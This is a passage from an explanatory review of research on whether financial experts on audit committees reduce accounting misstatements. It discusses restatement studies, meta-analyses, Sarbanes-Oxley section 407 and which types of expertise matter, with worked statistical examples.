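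Agrawal and Chadha describe this figure as a reduction of 0.22 in "the probability of restating", but it applies only within a pair in which one company is certain to have restated. An ordinary company's risk could not fall by 22 percentage points if it started at only a few percent.

The odds of restating are the chance that a company restates divided by the chance that it doesn't. The coefficient means that these odds are e^−0.94, or 0.39, times as high for companies with an expert as for companies without one. Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of companies without an expert restate over some period. Their odds are 4 to 96. Multiplying by 0.39 gives odds of about 1.6 to 96 for companies with an expert, which is a probability of about 1.6%. Out of every 1,000 companies in each group, 40 without an expert would restate, compared with about 16 with one.

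That is a big difference, but the estimate is imprecise. The regression used only 121 pairs because financial data were missing for the rest. Pairs in which both companies had an expert, or neither did, also provide almost no information about the effect of experts. The reported p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if experts made no difference, was 0.01. This implies a 95% confidence interval from about 20% to about 80% lower odds. In the illustration, the 16 restatements could therefore be anywhere from about 8 to 32.

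When Agrawal and Chadha accounted for other features of the board, such as whether the chief executive chaired it, the gap within a pair ranged from 18 to 24 points for an expert on the audit committee. It was about 30 points for an expert anywhere on the board. When they dropped the restatements that were arguably less serious, which had raised profit or followed new SEC guidance on when to record revenue, the gap for the audit committee grew to between 28 and 33 points. We would expect this if experts prevent misstatements, since a trained director should matter more for a false profit than for a technical correction.

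Another concern is that the study recorded who sat on each board shortly before the restatement, when the error might already have been in the accounts for years. An expert who joined after the error could not have prevented it. But the results were essentially the same for the 109 companies that announced their restatement within a year of the earliest year they had to correct.

### Smaller distortions and weak controls

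Most companies never restate, but many adjust their reported profit in ways that never require a correction. Researchers look for this practice, called earnings management, in unexplained accruals. A comparison of US companies with relatively high and relatively low unexplained accruals in 1996 found that aggressive earnings management was less common where audit committee members had more financial and governance expertise, where the committee showed signs of independence, and where it had a clear mandate.

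The association held for accounting choices that lowered profit as well as for those that raised it, which is notable because auditors tend to worry more about overstated profits. A company might want to lower its profit in a good year to save some for a bad one. For example, the manufacturer with $5 million of doubtful debts could set its reserve at $7 million and release the extra $2 million when sales fell.

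The comparison is less useful for estimating the size of the effect at a typical company. Choosing companies with high and low accruals makes a difference easier to detect but leaves out many companies in the middle.

Researchers can also study problems with internal controls, which can exist before any misstatement occurs. For example, a company has a control problem if an employee can change a reserve without a second person's approval, even if nobody has yet misused that gap. Krishnan (2005) found that companies whose audit committees had financial expertise were significantly less likely to have control problems, as were companies with independent audit committees. The result held for both levels of control problem in the study.

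The pattern is less consistent after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. At least one comparison from that period linked financial experts to better accruals and fewer serious control weaknesses, but not to fewer restatements. Experts may improve routine accounting without preventing the larger errors, or they may prevent some errors and uncover others, leaving the number of restatements about the same.

### What the pooled studies add

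There are so many studies, with such varied results, that a reader could find a paper to support almost any view. A meta-analysis reduces this problem by combining all the studies that meet set criteria. The analyst first converts each result to a common scale, often a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The analyst then averages the results, giving larger studies more weight.

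*Audit committee financial expertise and earnings quality* (Bilal, Chen and Komal, 2018) is the largest review of financial experts and the quality of accounts. It covers 90 studies and 165,529 firm-years (a firm-year is one company's accounts for one year). Companies with financial experts had higher earnings quality, a broad term for how much investors can rely on profit figures. The relationship was stronger for accounting experts than for other financial experts.

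The strength of the link between financial expertise and earnings quality also depended on whether the experts were independent and how busy they were, usually measured by how many other boards they sat on. It also varied with the country's corporate governance system and accounting standards, the role of the outside auditor, the measure of earnings quality, and the quality of the journal that published the study. An average across such varied conditions is therefore a poor guide to what one expert will do at one company. Bilal and colleagues nonetheless conclude that regulators should tighten the definition of a financial expert and that committees should have at least two.

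In an earlier review, *Audit committee effectiveness, audit quality and earnings management*, Inaam and Khamoussi (2016) pooled 58 studies and also found less earnings management at companies whose audit committees had more expertise. But they found the same for committees that were larger, were more independent or met more often. A company that takes its audit committee seriously probably does several of these things at once, so the lower earnings management is hard to attribute to expertise alone.

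In a sample of 165,529 firm-years, even a tiny correlation will be statistically significant. If the firm-years were independent, a correlation of 0.005 would pass the usual test. The true threshold is higher because the same companies appear in multiple years and in more than one study, but a statistically significant effect may still be too small to matter.

Across Agrawal and Chadha's whole sample, the correlation between having an expert on the audit committee and restating was −0.21. In practice, this meant that 32% of the 76 companies with an expert had restated, compared with 56% of the 240 companies without one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation that experts account for, about 4%, which makes the difference of 24 percentage points look trivial.

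The correlation also depends on how common restatements are in the sample. When they are rare, it can be close to zero even if the difference in risk is large. Agrawal and Chadha built their sample so that half the companies had restated. In the earlier illustration, the restatement rate was 4% without an expert and 1.6% with one, which is 60% lower. If a third of those companies had an expert, the correlation would be only about −0.06, even though the odds ratio is the same as in the matched sample.

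Earnings management is different because every company has some level of unexplained accruals. If the correlation between having an expert and a score for earnings quality were 0.06, again with experts at a third of companies, the average company with an expert would score better than about 55% of the companies without one, instead of 50%. An investor choosing between two companies would learn very little from that, but a regulator responsible for thousands might still consider the improvement worthwhile if the experts caused it.

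More recent meta-analyses mostly cover other outcomes. Altin (2024), in *Audit committee characteristics and firm performance*, pooled 39 studies published between 2012 and 2022 and found that companies with more expertise on the audit committee performed better. This doesn't show whether their accounts were more accurate, because a company that inflates its profit also appears to perform better, at least until the misstatement is discovered. Arslan, Mubeen and colleagues (2024), in *Audit Committee Characteristics and Sustainability Disclosures*, combined 93 studies of what companies disclose on sustainability, which is less closely related to misstatement than performance is.

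Pooling also cannot remove an error that the original studies share. If well-run companies attract experts in all 90 studies, the average will include that effect, and the large sample will make the biased average look more certain.

Researchers also disagree about whether the association justifies a rule. A working paper, *Audit Committee Financial Expertise, Competing Corporate Governance Mechanisms, and Earnings Management*, found that other governance arrangements were equally effective at improving financial reporting, and concluded that companies should be free to choose their own combination. On this view, adding an expert helps most at a company with few other checks, and a uniform requirement would make some companies pay for oversight they already have.

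### Errors that nobody finds

Restatements reflect only the errors that someone caught, so a good financial expert could lower their number by preventing errors or raise it by exposing them.

Counting restatements can make experts look harmful even when they reduce misstatements, because experts may also help uncover errors. If 100 of 1,000 companies without experts publish a material error, and investigators, auditors and staff eventually find 40% of these errors, there will be 40 restatements. If each company had an expert, perhaps only 60 would publish an error, but the experts' better questions might help uncover 80% of the errors. There would then be 48 restatements, even though misstatements had fallen by 40%.

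Companies often find the errors themselves, and they initiated at least 72 of the 159 restatements in Agrawal and Chadha's sample. Regulators initiated 25, outside auditors initiated 15, and the initiator of the other 47 was unclear. Any one of those 72 errors could easily have become public because an audit committee pressed management for answers.

If experts do help to uncover errors, studies of restatements understate how many errors experts prevent. In the earlier illustration, 40 companies in 1,000 restated without experts and 16 with them, a drop of 60%. If errors were found at 40% of the companies that had them in the first group and 60% in the second, the number of companies with errors would have fallen from 100 to about 27, a drop of 73%.

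The bias could also run the other way if experts helped companies hide errors. Agrawal and Chadha thought this unlikely because independent directors have little to gain from a cover-up. Their main jobs are elsewhere, and they risk their reputations and their own money if caught. This argument is persuasive for outright fraud, but less so for honest disagreements about whether an error is large enough to be material. Someone who knows the accounting rules well is also better equipped to argue that a correction isn't needed.

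Some companies in the comparison group may also have had undiscovered errors. Agrawal and Chadha treated these matched companies as having no serious accounting problems because they assumed such problems eventually come to light. If the undiscovered errors were mostly at companies without experts, the true difference in how often companies with good and bad accounts had experts would be larger than the study found.

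Measures of earnings management don't depend on anyone discovering an error, but they are much less direct. Agrawal and Chadha point out that a restatement is practically an admission, while a study of accruals has "no 'smoking gun'". Unexplained accruals also reflect honest events, such as a slow-paying customer or a sudden change in sales.

Random noise of this kind makes a real relationship look weaker. If manipulation accounts for a quarter of the variation in unexplained accruals, and honest differences between businesses account for the rest, a true correlation of −0.20 between expertise and manipulation would appear as −0.10. This is because the noise multiplies the correlation by the square root of one quarter, which is one half. Small correlations in the accrual studies are therefore compatible with a larger effect on actual manipulation.

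Some of the noise is systematic, however. Fast-growing companies tend to have large accruals because their customers' unpaid bills and their inventories grow along with sales, and a model that only partly adjusts for growth will make them look as if they are manipulating earnings. If experienced finance directors prefer to join stable companies, those companies will have both more experts and smaller unexplained accruals, even if no company has manipulated its earnings.

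## Did requiring financial experts cause the improvement?

Nobody has shown convincingly that requiring financial experts made company accounts more accurate. The most direct test compares 26 US companies that added an expert after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act with similar companies that already had one. Restatements fell about 6 percentage points more at the companies that added an expert, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Studies of experts who joined audit committees after the Act mostly find weaker effects than earlier research did, or no effect.

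### How good accounts can attract experts

The selection problem arises because directors and companies choose each other. Suppose two companies each offer a seat to a retired controller. One has accurate accounts, while the finance chief of the other can't explain why a reserve shrank. A scandal would damage the controller's reputation, so she joins the first company. It now has an expert and accurate accounts, but the accounts were accurate before she came. Directors do seem to behave this way. *The triangular relationship between audit committee characteristics, audit input and financial reporting quality* (Kim, Segal and colleagues, 2012) cites research showing that reputable directors tend to pick companies with smaller unexplained accruals.

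A powerful chief executive can produce the same pattern. An executive who wants freedom to adjust reported profit will prefer undemanding directors on the audit committee and will also press for a cheaper, less thorough audit. The company then has poor accounts and no expert on the committee, but the lack of an expert may not have caused the poor accounts.

*More than solely reactive*, a study of audit committee resignations, suggests that some directors leave before a misstatement becomes public. A researcher who looks at the committee shortly before the restatement may therefore find no expert on it, even though one was there when the company published the false figures.

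Companies with financial experts on their audit committees can have fewer misstatements even if the experts have no effect. Suppose there are 500 well-run companies, of which 2% misstate their accounts with or without an expert, and 500 badly run ones, of which 10% do. If 300 of the well-run companies and 100 of the badly run ones have experts, 16 of the 400 companies with experts (4%) would misstate their accounts, compared with 44 of the 600 without (about 7%). A study of association would therefore find that companies with experts misstate about 45% less often.

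Researchers can adjust for size, profitability and other recorded characteristics, but not for managers' honesty, which no database records. A better approach is to compare each company with its own past, which removes the effect of anything about it that stays the same. *Audit committee accounting expertise and changes in financial reporting quality* (Rich, 2009) did this for 1,590 appointments to audit committees between 2003 and 2005. Overall, the quality of a company's accounts did not change detectably after an accounting expert joined, although companies with strong governance improved more than those with weak governance.

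That result is evidence against a large effect, but a before-and-after comparison also reflects everything else that happened in those years. Congress had just rewritten the rules on auditing, and investors were nervous about fraud. To separate the experts' effect from these other influences, researchers need a second group of companies that went through the same years without having to change their committees.

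### Twenty-six companies that added an expert

Difference-in-differences estimates the rule's effect by taking the change at companies that had to alter their boards and subtracting the change at companies that already complied. The estimate is valid if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

Kim and colleagues applied the method to three requirements for audit committees: at least one financial expert, at least three members, and only independent directors. They began with 672 US companies outside finance and utilities, most of them in the S&P 1500 index. They compared companies that failed a requirement in 2002 but met it by 2005 with companies that met all three requirements in both years.

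A director counted as an expert if his or her biography listed a past or present job as an accountant, auditor, chief financial officer, controller, chief executive or chairman. This is close to the SEC's broad definition, and few companies lacked such a director. Only 33 companies failed the expert requirement in 2002 and later met it, and 26 of these had complete data.

For each year, the researchers matched each of the 26 with a comparison company of similar size, profitability, share price volatility and number of business segments. They also matched on type of auditor and on the share of assets made up of inventory and unpaid customer bills. The sample was too small to match by industry as well.

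They then recorded, for each year, whether the company later had to correct that year's accounts. The rates look high because one restatement often corrects several years of accounts, and each of those years counts separately.

| Share of yearly accounts later restated | 2001–2003 | 2004–2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that added an expert | 31.43% | 24.36% | −7.07 points |
| Matched companies that already complied | 18.57% | 17.95% | −0.62 points |
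| Difference between the groups | 12.86 points | 6.41 points | −6.45 points |

The calculation is:

(24.36 − 31.43) − (17.95 − 18.57) = −7.07 − (−0.62) = −6.45 percentage points

The companies that added a financial expert started with far more restatements than the companies they were matched with, then closed about half the gap. If the expert caused this, the improvement was substantial.

However, these percentages are based on few restatements. The companies that added an expert restated 22 of 70 yearly accounts in the first period and 19 of 78 in the second. If their restatement rate had changed only as much as that of the matched companies, they would have restated about 24 in the second period. The estimated effect is therefore about five yearly accounts, and a single company correcting three years of accounts would account for three of them.

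The p-value for the difference was 0.51, so a gap at least this large would appear about half the time even if experts had no effect. The corresponding 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 26 percentage points to a rise of about 13. That range is too narrow, because the calculation treats several years of accounts from one company as if they came from separate companies.

### What the regressions add

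Kim and colleagues based their conclusion on regressions, which adjust for remaining differences between the matched companies. The results for the three requirements were:

| Requirement | Companies that changed | Difference in restatement rates | Coefficient, matched companies | Coefficient, all companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one financial expert | 26 | −6.45 points (p = 0.51) | −1.199 (p < 0.001) | −0.119 (p = 0.18) |
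| At least three members | 52 | −0.48 points (p = 0.95) | −0.102 (p = 0.33) | −0.057 (p = 0.72) |
| Only independent directors | 72 | −4.42 points (p = 0.40) | −0.158 (p = 0.001) | −0.104 (p = 0.59) |

The matched regression for experts looks decisive. It estimates the chance that, in a given pair and year, the company that added an expert restated its accounts and its match did not. The coefficient of −1.199 means the odds of this fell by about 70% after 2003 (e^−1.199 is 0.30). For two otherwise identical companies, the chance fell from about 25% to about 9%.

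That is much more than the raw figures suggest. If restatements at the two companies in a pair were unrelated, the raw rates would imply a fall from about 26% to 20%. Some of the gap may reflect adjustments for factors such as size and profitability, but some may come from how the regression treats time. It includes one marker for the whole period from 2004 to 2006 and others for individual years. These overlap because the year determines the period, so the coefficient may compare particular years instead of the two full periods.

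The very small p-value is also unreliable. Events in a given year can affect many companies at once, and Kim and colleagues corrected for this with a method that needs dozens of years of data to work well. They had only six years of data, and with so few, the correction tends to make estimates look more precise than they are.

Before the reform, companies without an expert restated more often than their matches, at 31% against 19%. The researchers were also puzzled by their regression's negative starting value, which they took to mean the opposite. The negative value only means that fewer than half the pairs had a restatement at the company without an expert and none at its match.

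The last column of the table is probably the most trustworthy. There, Kim and colleagues compared the same 26 companies with every company that already complied, 1,913 yearly accounts in all, and allowed for repeated observations of the same company. The estimated reduction in the odds of restating shrank to about 11% and was not statistically significant. When they instead kept the matched pairs but dropped 2003 and 2004, the years in which most companies were adjusting, the coefficient was −0.621, which is still statistically significant by their method but only about half as large as the original.

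All the main estimates for the expert requirement point toward fewer restatements, but the estimated reduction ranges from large to negligible depending on the comparison group. Kim and colleagues conclude that the results justify the reforms, but this variation makes that conclusion less certain for the expert requirement.

### Would these companies have improved anyway?

Even a precise estimate would measure the rule's effect only if the two groups would have changed in parallel without the rule. There are several reasons to doubt that they would have.

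Section 407 allowed companies to explain why they had no financial expert instead of adding one. Kim and colleagues left out companies that still had none in 2005, so their 26 companies had all added one. A board that recruited an expert when it could have explained may also have decided to clean up its accounts.

Companies could also anticipate the rule. The exchanges had required some financial skill on audit committees since 1999, and Congress passed the Act a year before companies had to disclose their experts. If a board began to correct its practices in 2002, some of the improvement falls in the "before" period, and the method understates the effect. On the other hand, investors put unusual pressure on companies with visibly weak committees after Enron. Such a company might have hired a new finance chief in response, and the method would then count the finance chief's work as an effect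 of the expert.

The rest of the Act may have affected the groups differently, although Kim and colleagues assume that its other provisions cancel out because they applied to every company. The Act required managers to assess their internal controls, and required larger companies to have an auditor examine them as well. These requirements would change little at a manufacturer where a second manager already approved every change to a reserve, but they could prevent the next misstatement at one without such a control, whether or not an expert sat on the committee. Companies without experts tended to have weaker controls before the Act, so they had more to gain from these requirements.

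The new scrutiny of controls also uncovered old errors. Restatements surged in the mid-2000s, and serious ones then fell steadily from 2005 to 2012. Kim and colleagues assigned each restatement to the years it corrected, so an error that an auditor found in 2005 could raise the restatement rate for 2002. If companies without experts had more undiscovered old errors, their "before" rate would be high and the later fall would look like an improvement in oversight.

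Finally, many companies changed several things at once. Of the 108 that failed any requirement, 38 failed more than one. A company that replaced a relative of the chief executive with a retired auditor gained both an expert and an independent director, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

It is also somewhat unclear how an expert would have helped. In the matched comparison, restatements fell whether or not the company switched to an auditor that specialized in its industry, and Kim and colleagues infer that the committee itself was responsible. But in the comparison with all companies, restatements fell only at those that had switched to such an auditor. This suggests that better auditing may have caused much of the fall, though the expert may still have played a role by recommending the switch.

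### Did investors gain from the 1999 standards?

The rules on committee size and independence were a larger experiment, but they did not test expertise. *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes on Audit Committee...* (Kim and Klein, 2017) studied the exchanges' requirement that audit committees have at least three members, all independent. Only 41% of the 1,122 companies in its sample met both conditions in 1998.

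Kim and Klein first looked at share prices. If investors thought the rule would make companies better run, the shares of companies that had to change should have risen whenever the rule became more likely. They found eight such occasions, from Arthur Levitt's speech in September 1998 to the SEC's approval in December 1999. After adjusting for market-wide movements, share prices rose by an average of about 0.05% per occasion, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Companies that had to change did no better than those that already complied. This was true even of companies with a history of restatements or earnings management, which should have had the most to gain.

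Kim and Klein also ran a difference-in-differences test on 920 companies, because share prices would not reflect a benefit that investors did not foresee. They compared the year before Levitt's speech with the year starting in June 2001, by which time companies had to comply. Restatements, fraud and earnings management changed no differently at companies that had to alter their committees than at those that did not.

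This study improves on Kim and colleagues' by checking whether the two groups were on similar paths before the rule. They mostly were, with a weak exception for restatements and a clearer one for earnings management. The study's main weakness is its timing. Between the two years it compares, the SEC changed how companies release information to investors, and the Enron scandal broke during the second year.

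The 1999 standards also required one committee member to have financial expertise, so the price reactions cover that requirement too. But Kim and Klein did not separate companies by whether they met it, so their finding of no benefit does not apply to it directly. They also found that between 1998 and 2002, the share of companies with at least one accounting expert on the committee rose by 13 percentage points among those that had to change their committees and by 10 points among those that did not. Experts were therefore already becoming more common before section 407, even at companies that did not have to change.

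Other research is more favorable to independence. *The effect of governance reforms on financial reporting fraud* (2016) also compares companies that had to change with companies that already complied. Requiring more independent directors on the whole board significantly reduced fraud, while requiring a fully independent audit committee had a weaker effect. Independent directors elsewhere on the board may therefore account for part of any improvement after 2002.

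### Experts who joined after the Act

Most of the research linking experts to better accounts used data from before 2002, or from committees whose members had joined before then. Companies that recruited an expert then usually did so because they wanted one. Once the rule made it embarrassing not to have an expert, companies had a reason to find someone who only met the minimum qualifications. Szerwo (2017), in *Audit Committee Expertise*, examined whether the earlier findings still held after this change.

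He used 24,163 yearly accounts from 2006 to 2014, when companies had already adapted to most of the Act's requirements. The share of audit committee members who were accounting experts rose from 19.5% in 2002 to 36.7% in 2014. Financial experts were associated with better accruals and fewer control weaknesses, but not with fewer of the restatements in which a company warns investors not to rely on its old accounts. There were only 666 such restatements, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

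Szerwo then separated experts by when they first joined the audit committee of any US public company. He was most interested in former audit firm partners, who know as much about misstatements as anyone. On a typical committee of four, replacing another member with a former partner first appointed before 2002 was associated with a drop in the predicted chance of a restatement from 2.1% to 1.2%, and of a serious control weakness from 2.4% to 1.4%. He found no detectable relationship between having former partners first appointed in 2002 or later and restatements, control weaknesses or accruals.

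This difference is unlikely to have arisen only because former partners served at better companies. It also appeared at companies that recruited former partners after the Act, and companies with better accounts in one year were no more likely to appoint a former partner the next.

Szerwo concludes that section 407 weakened the link between expertise and good accounts, and that the law did not have its intended effect. That may be right, since companies that only needed someone who qualified would have had less reason to look for someone forceful. But directors appointed before 2002 also had at least several more years of practice by the time of the study. Those still serving in 2010 had been re-elected repeatedly, and less capable directors may not have been. The result is also statistically fragile, because only the finding on control weaknesses passes the usual 5% threshold on the stricter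 two-sided test.

### Romano's criticism and the cost of the rules

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, made the best-known case against the Act's board rules in a 2005 article that called them "quack corporate governance". She argued that Congress had legislated in a panic and ignored existing research, most of which found no benefit from fully independent audit committees. She wanted such rules to be optional, so that companies could decline them if they made no sense for that company.

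Robert Prentice and David Spence, business law scholars at the University of Texas, replied that research from before and after the Act supported it more strongly than Romano said. John Coffee of Columbia Law School later defended lawmaking in a crisis, arguing that well-organized business interests block reform in normal times, so legislators who wait for calm will usually do nothing.

Kim and Klein's later results support Romano's doubts about requiring full independence. But they found little sign of the "window-dressing" she expected, in which companies would comply by moving existing directors onto the audit committee. Companies with few independent directors mostly recruited new directors instead. Her criticism also applies less to section 407 than to the rest of the Act, because a company may already decline to have an expert.

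The Sarbanes-Oxley reforms made directors more expensive. Linck, Netter and Yang (2009) studied 8,000 public companies in *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*. They found that the reforms increased demand for outside directors but made the job harder and riskier, so fewer people were willing to do it. Board committees met more often, and premiums for directors' liability insurance doubled. Director pay rose by more than 50%, according to the University of Georgia's *Study finds surge in director pay following landmark Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*.

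The new directors were more likely than the old ones to be financial experts, lawyers, consultants or retired executives. Many were also new to the job. *The impact of governance reform on board functioning firm value*, a paper on first-time directors, cites Chen and Moers's finding that newcomers largely filled the shortage. This fits Szerwo's finding that experts who joined before the Act had a stronger record than those who joined after it.

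Some of the cost fell on companies with small boards. Around the time of the 1999 rule, the shares of companies with only two independent directors did worse than other companies' shares. Kim and Klein suggest that investors expected these companies to spend money finding and paying a third independent director, or to lose a board structure that suited them.

The cost of the expert alone is harder to isolate. After adjusting for company characteristics, Kim and colleagues estimated that audit fees rose about 28% more at companies that added an expert than at matched companies. An expert might well ask for a more thorough audit. But before the adjustment, fees had risen slightly less at the companies that added an expert, so the estimate depends heavily on the adjustment. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the expert requirement's benefit to compare with any of these figures.

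### Having an expert, naming one and being made to appoint one

Many studies examine the effect of having a financial expert, but most show only an association. A capable expert plausibly catches some errors that other directors would miss. Studies of appointments suggest that adding an expert helps less, on average, than the raw gap between companies with and without experts implies.

The closest study of the disclosure rule attributes little of the improvement to it. In a University of Leeds doctoral thesis, *Audit Committee, Corporate Governance and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act 2002*, Ld (2008) sorted 315 S&P 500 companies by how they responded to the rule.

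| Expert before July 2003 | Expert in the following year | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 220 |
| No | No | 70 |
| No | Yes | 19 |
| Yes | No | 6 |

Unlike Kim and colleagues, Ld included companies that never had an expert. Their accounts, as judged by unexplained accruals, improved more than those of companies that kept or added one. Accounts got worse at the six companies that lost their expert. The thesis can't show that experts were useless, because only 19 companies added one and it had only a single year in which to see the effect. The improvement at companies that never had an expert presumably came from the Act's other provisions or the general fear of scandal.

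The thesis also found that, before the Act, board independence and insider stock ownership helped predict which companies had a financial expert. Afterward they mattered much less, and Ld concludes that companies were mainly appointing experts to comply. Disclosure therefore seems to have changed who sat on audit committees, even though companies could still choose not to appoint an expert. Some of the change would have happened anyway, because experts were already becoming more common before 2002, and the exchanges' own rules also encouraged companies to appoint them.

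Kim and Klein proposed that the SEC might consider treating independence the way section 407 treats expertise, by requiring companies to disclose who sits on their audit committees instead of requiring the committees to be independent. No study has isolated what investors gain from learning the expert's name.

The effect of requiring companies to appoint an expert is the least studied of the three. The US rules never required an expert who met the SEC's definition, and no known natural experiment from 2020 to 2026 isolates such a requirement in any country. The closest recent experiments change something else about the board. *Audit Committee Oversight and Bank Financial Reporting Quality* (Chronopoulos, Rempoutsika and Wilson, 2023) uses a US law that made listed banking groups with more than $10 billion in assets separate their audit committee from their risk committee. *One-woman director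 mandate and earnings quality* (Bansal, 2023) uses an Indian law that required certain companies to appoint a woman to the board, and includes financial expertise only as something that might alter the law's effect.

A size threshold like the American one would be ideal for testing an expert requirement, because companies just above and just below it are otherwise similar. Such a test may already be possible in the European Union, where national governments can exempt some companies from the EU's stricter expert requirement. Researchers could compare exempt companies with similar ones that had to find an expert, if there were enough companies in each group.

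## Which kind of financial expertise makes the difference?

Accounting experts, meaning directors who have prepared or audited accounts themselves, have the best record on audit committees. Most studies that separate the types of expertise find better accounts at companies with accounting experts on the committee, but little or no benefit from supervisory experts, who are mostly chief executives. The evidence is thinner and less consistent for finance experts, meaning the bankers, analysts and investors who read other companies' accounts for a living. A few studies find no difference between the types. Part of the disagreement may arise because researchers classify directors in very different ways.

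Companies mostly named the kind of expert with the weakest record. About two years after the disclosure rule took effect, CFO magazine looked up the roughly 850 people whom Fortune 500 companies had named as financial experts. More than half were current or former chief executives, about 16% had been finance chiefs, and 8% had been public auditors. One of Citigroup's experts was a former university president whose field was psychology, and the bank's notice to shareholders listed no financial experience for that person.

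### How share prices responded

Investors seem to have distinguished accounting expertise from broader financial expertise before the SEC put both under one label. DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, studied 702 outside directors who joined audit committees before the Sarbanes-Oxley rules took effect. They measured how much each company's share price moved over the three days around the announcement, beyond what they would otherwise have expected. Prices rose when the new director was an accounting expert, but there was no reaction when the director had only broader financial skills.

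The rise averaged 1.3%, or $13 million for a $1 billion company, according to CFO magazine. Given how the study worked, this is presumably the rise at the announcement, although the magazine calls it a premium for companies with accounting experts on the committee.

The 1.3% measures what investors expected, and they may have been reacting to more than the director's future work. Experts tend to avoid companies with doubtful accounts, so an expert's decision to join a board suggests that the accounts are sound. The share price could rise for that reason even if the director did nothing to improve oversight.

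The price rise was also concentrated at companies with relatively strong governance. DeFond and colleagues suggest that a well-run board is more likely than a weak one to use the expert's knowledge to benefit shareholders.

### Whose accounts were better

Several studies have compared the types of expert by the quality of their companies' accounts. One measure is accruals quality, or how closely a company's accruals match the cash it collects and pays in the surrounding years. The manufacturer that reserved $3 million for unpaid bills and then lost $5 million on them would score badly.

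Dhaliwal, Naiker and Navissi (2010), in *The Association Between Accruals Quality and the Characteristics of Accounting Experts*, studied how the types of expert work together, using data from after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Finance experts complemented accounting experts, apparently because the finance experts knew the business and its industry. For example, a banker might know that a big customer's industry is in trouble, and an accountant would know how that should affect the reserve. Supervisory experts did not complement either group. Accounting experts did more good when they were independent, sat on fewer other boards and had served at the company for less time.

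The same study found that accounting experts prefer to join companies that already have better accruals, which is the selection problem again. The main results held after statistical adjustments for this problem, but such adjustments depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

Another measure is conservatism, which means requiring stronger evidence to record gains than losses. A conservative company records a $2 million loss when it expects to lose a lawsuit, but waits for the verdict before recording a $2 million win. In *Does the SOX definition of an accounting expert matter?*, Krishnan and Visvanathan (2008) linked audit committee expertise to more conservative accounts at S&P 500 companies, but only when they counted accounting experts alone. Even for accounting experts, they found no such link at companies with weak boards.

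This result depends somewhat on how researchers measure conservatism. In a University of Alabama dissertation, *Three essays on audit committees and financial reporting quality*, companies that added accounting expertise became more conservative on a measure based on accruals but not on one that compares book value with market value. Conservative accounting can also be inaccurate, as when a company reserves $7 million against $5 million of bad debts.

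Most of these comparisons are between accountants and everyone else. *Audit Committee Financial Expertise, Competing Corporate Governance Mechanisms, and Earnings Management*, a 2006 working paper by Joseph Carcello and colleagues, also compares different kinds of non-accountants. It covers 283 US companies in the first year of the disclosure rule. Companies with an accounting expert had smaller unexplained accruals, while the other named experts as a group made no detectable difference. When the researchers divided that group, senior executives of other companies still made no detectable difference, but the remaining experts, among them investment bankers, venture capitalists, lawyers and academics, were associated with less earnings management.

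This supports the SEC's decision to let bankers and analysts qualify, but only weakly, because just 28 of the 157 non-accounting experts in the sample were not senior executives. It also affects how to read the share price study. Carcello and colleagues report that DeFond's team defined a non-accounting expert as the chief executive or president of a business, so the flat market reaction applies to executives, not bankers.

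The studies conflict on where an accounting expert is most useful. The share price and conservatism results suggest that the expert needs a strong board, but in the working paper an expert reduced earnings management only at companies whose other governance was weak. Both could be true, because a strong board may give an expert the backing to challenge management but also leave fewer problems for the expert to find.

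The governance scores are too crude to settle the question. The working paper's score, adapted from DeFond's, gives a company one point for each of six features: a small board, a board at least 60% independent, an audit committee that is large relative to the board, a fully independent audit committee, strong shareholder rights, and high ownership by institutions such as pension funds. A company with three points counts as strong. The score doesn't measure whether anyone listens to the expert. The evidence that experts and good governance substitute for each other was also marginally significant at best.

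### Why having done the work helps

The likely explanation is that an accounting expert has done the tasks the committee oversees. To catch the manufacturer's false reserve, for example, a director has to notice that the reserve fell by two-fifths while sales on credit did not. She then has to know what evidence would justify the change, such as a list of unpaid bills by age, letters from customers' lawyers, and payments received after year-end. Finally, she has to judge the answer. If the auditor says that his staff tested a sample of customers, she can ask how they chose it and whether it included the largest overdue accounts.

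A chief executive may manage the first step but not the second. Christine Russell, a finance chief who served as an audit committee's expert, told the publication CFO that chief executives tend to read financial statements "with more of an eye toward performance". Roman Weil, an accounting professor at the University of Chicago, gave the example of a company with many foreign exchange contracts. A director should want to know whether the company is hedging to reduce its risk or speculating, which adds to it. "You'd have to understand accounting just to think about it," Weil said.

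Three tests of how auditors behave come closer to this mechanism than the studies of accounts do. An audit is hard for its buyer to judge even after paying for it, much like a car repair. The auditor can therefore do too much work, to protect its reputation and please inspectors, or too little. Niccum (2021), in *Audit committees benefit from including experts with accounting experience, study finds*, describes what James Hansen, Ling Lei Lisic, Timothy Seidel and Mike Wilkins expected and found:

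- When a change in auditing standards reduced the work an audit required, companies with accounting expertise on the committee paid lower fees.
- After a company fixed a serious control weakness, it paid a smaller extra fee if the committee had accounting expertise.
- Where auditors competed hard for clients, which can tempt them to cut corners, companies with accounting expertise were less likely to restate.

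Accounting experts who can tell necessary audit work from unnecessary work would produce all three results. A simple preference for more auditing would not explain the lower fees in the first two cases, nor would a preference for cheap audits explain why restatements were rarer in the third. Some of the effects were stronger at companies with smaller audit firms. These firms face less pressure from lawsuits and reputation, so the audit committee's own scrutiny matters more.

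Accounting expertise helps only with problems that appear in the accounts. A manufacturer that is $2 million short of its profit target can postpone a $2 million advertising campaign instead of adjusting the reserve. This practice, which researchers call real earnings management, may hurt the business, but the accounts remain accurate. Carcello and colleagues found that companies with accounting experts did more of it through unusual cuts in discretionary spending such as research and advertising. Executives who can't get a doubtful reserve past the committee may be turning to methods that the committee doesn't review.

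### Auditors, internal auditors and industry insiders

If experience of the task makes the difference, former auditors should do better than accountants in general, because their past work is closest to an audit committee's. *Audit Committee Competence and Earnings Management in Europe* tested this on 142 companies from France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom between 2006 and 2013. The researchers reviewed the careers of 1,054 directors and recorded four kinds of experience.

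They first tested whether having at least one member with a given kind of experience made a difference to unexplained accruals, and found no difference for any of the four kinds. They then tested the share of the committee with each kind of experience. They found less earnings management where former auditors made up more of the committee, and no significant result for the other three kinds.

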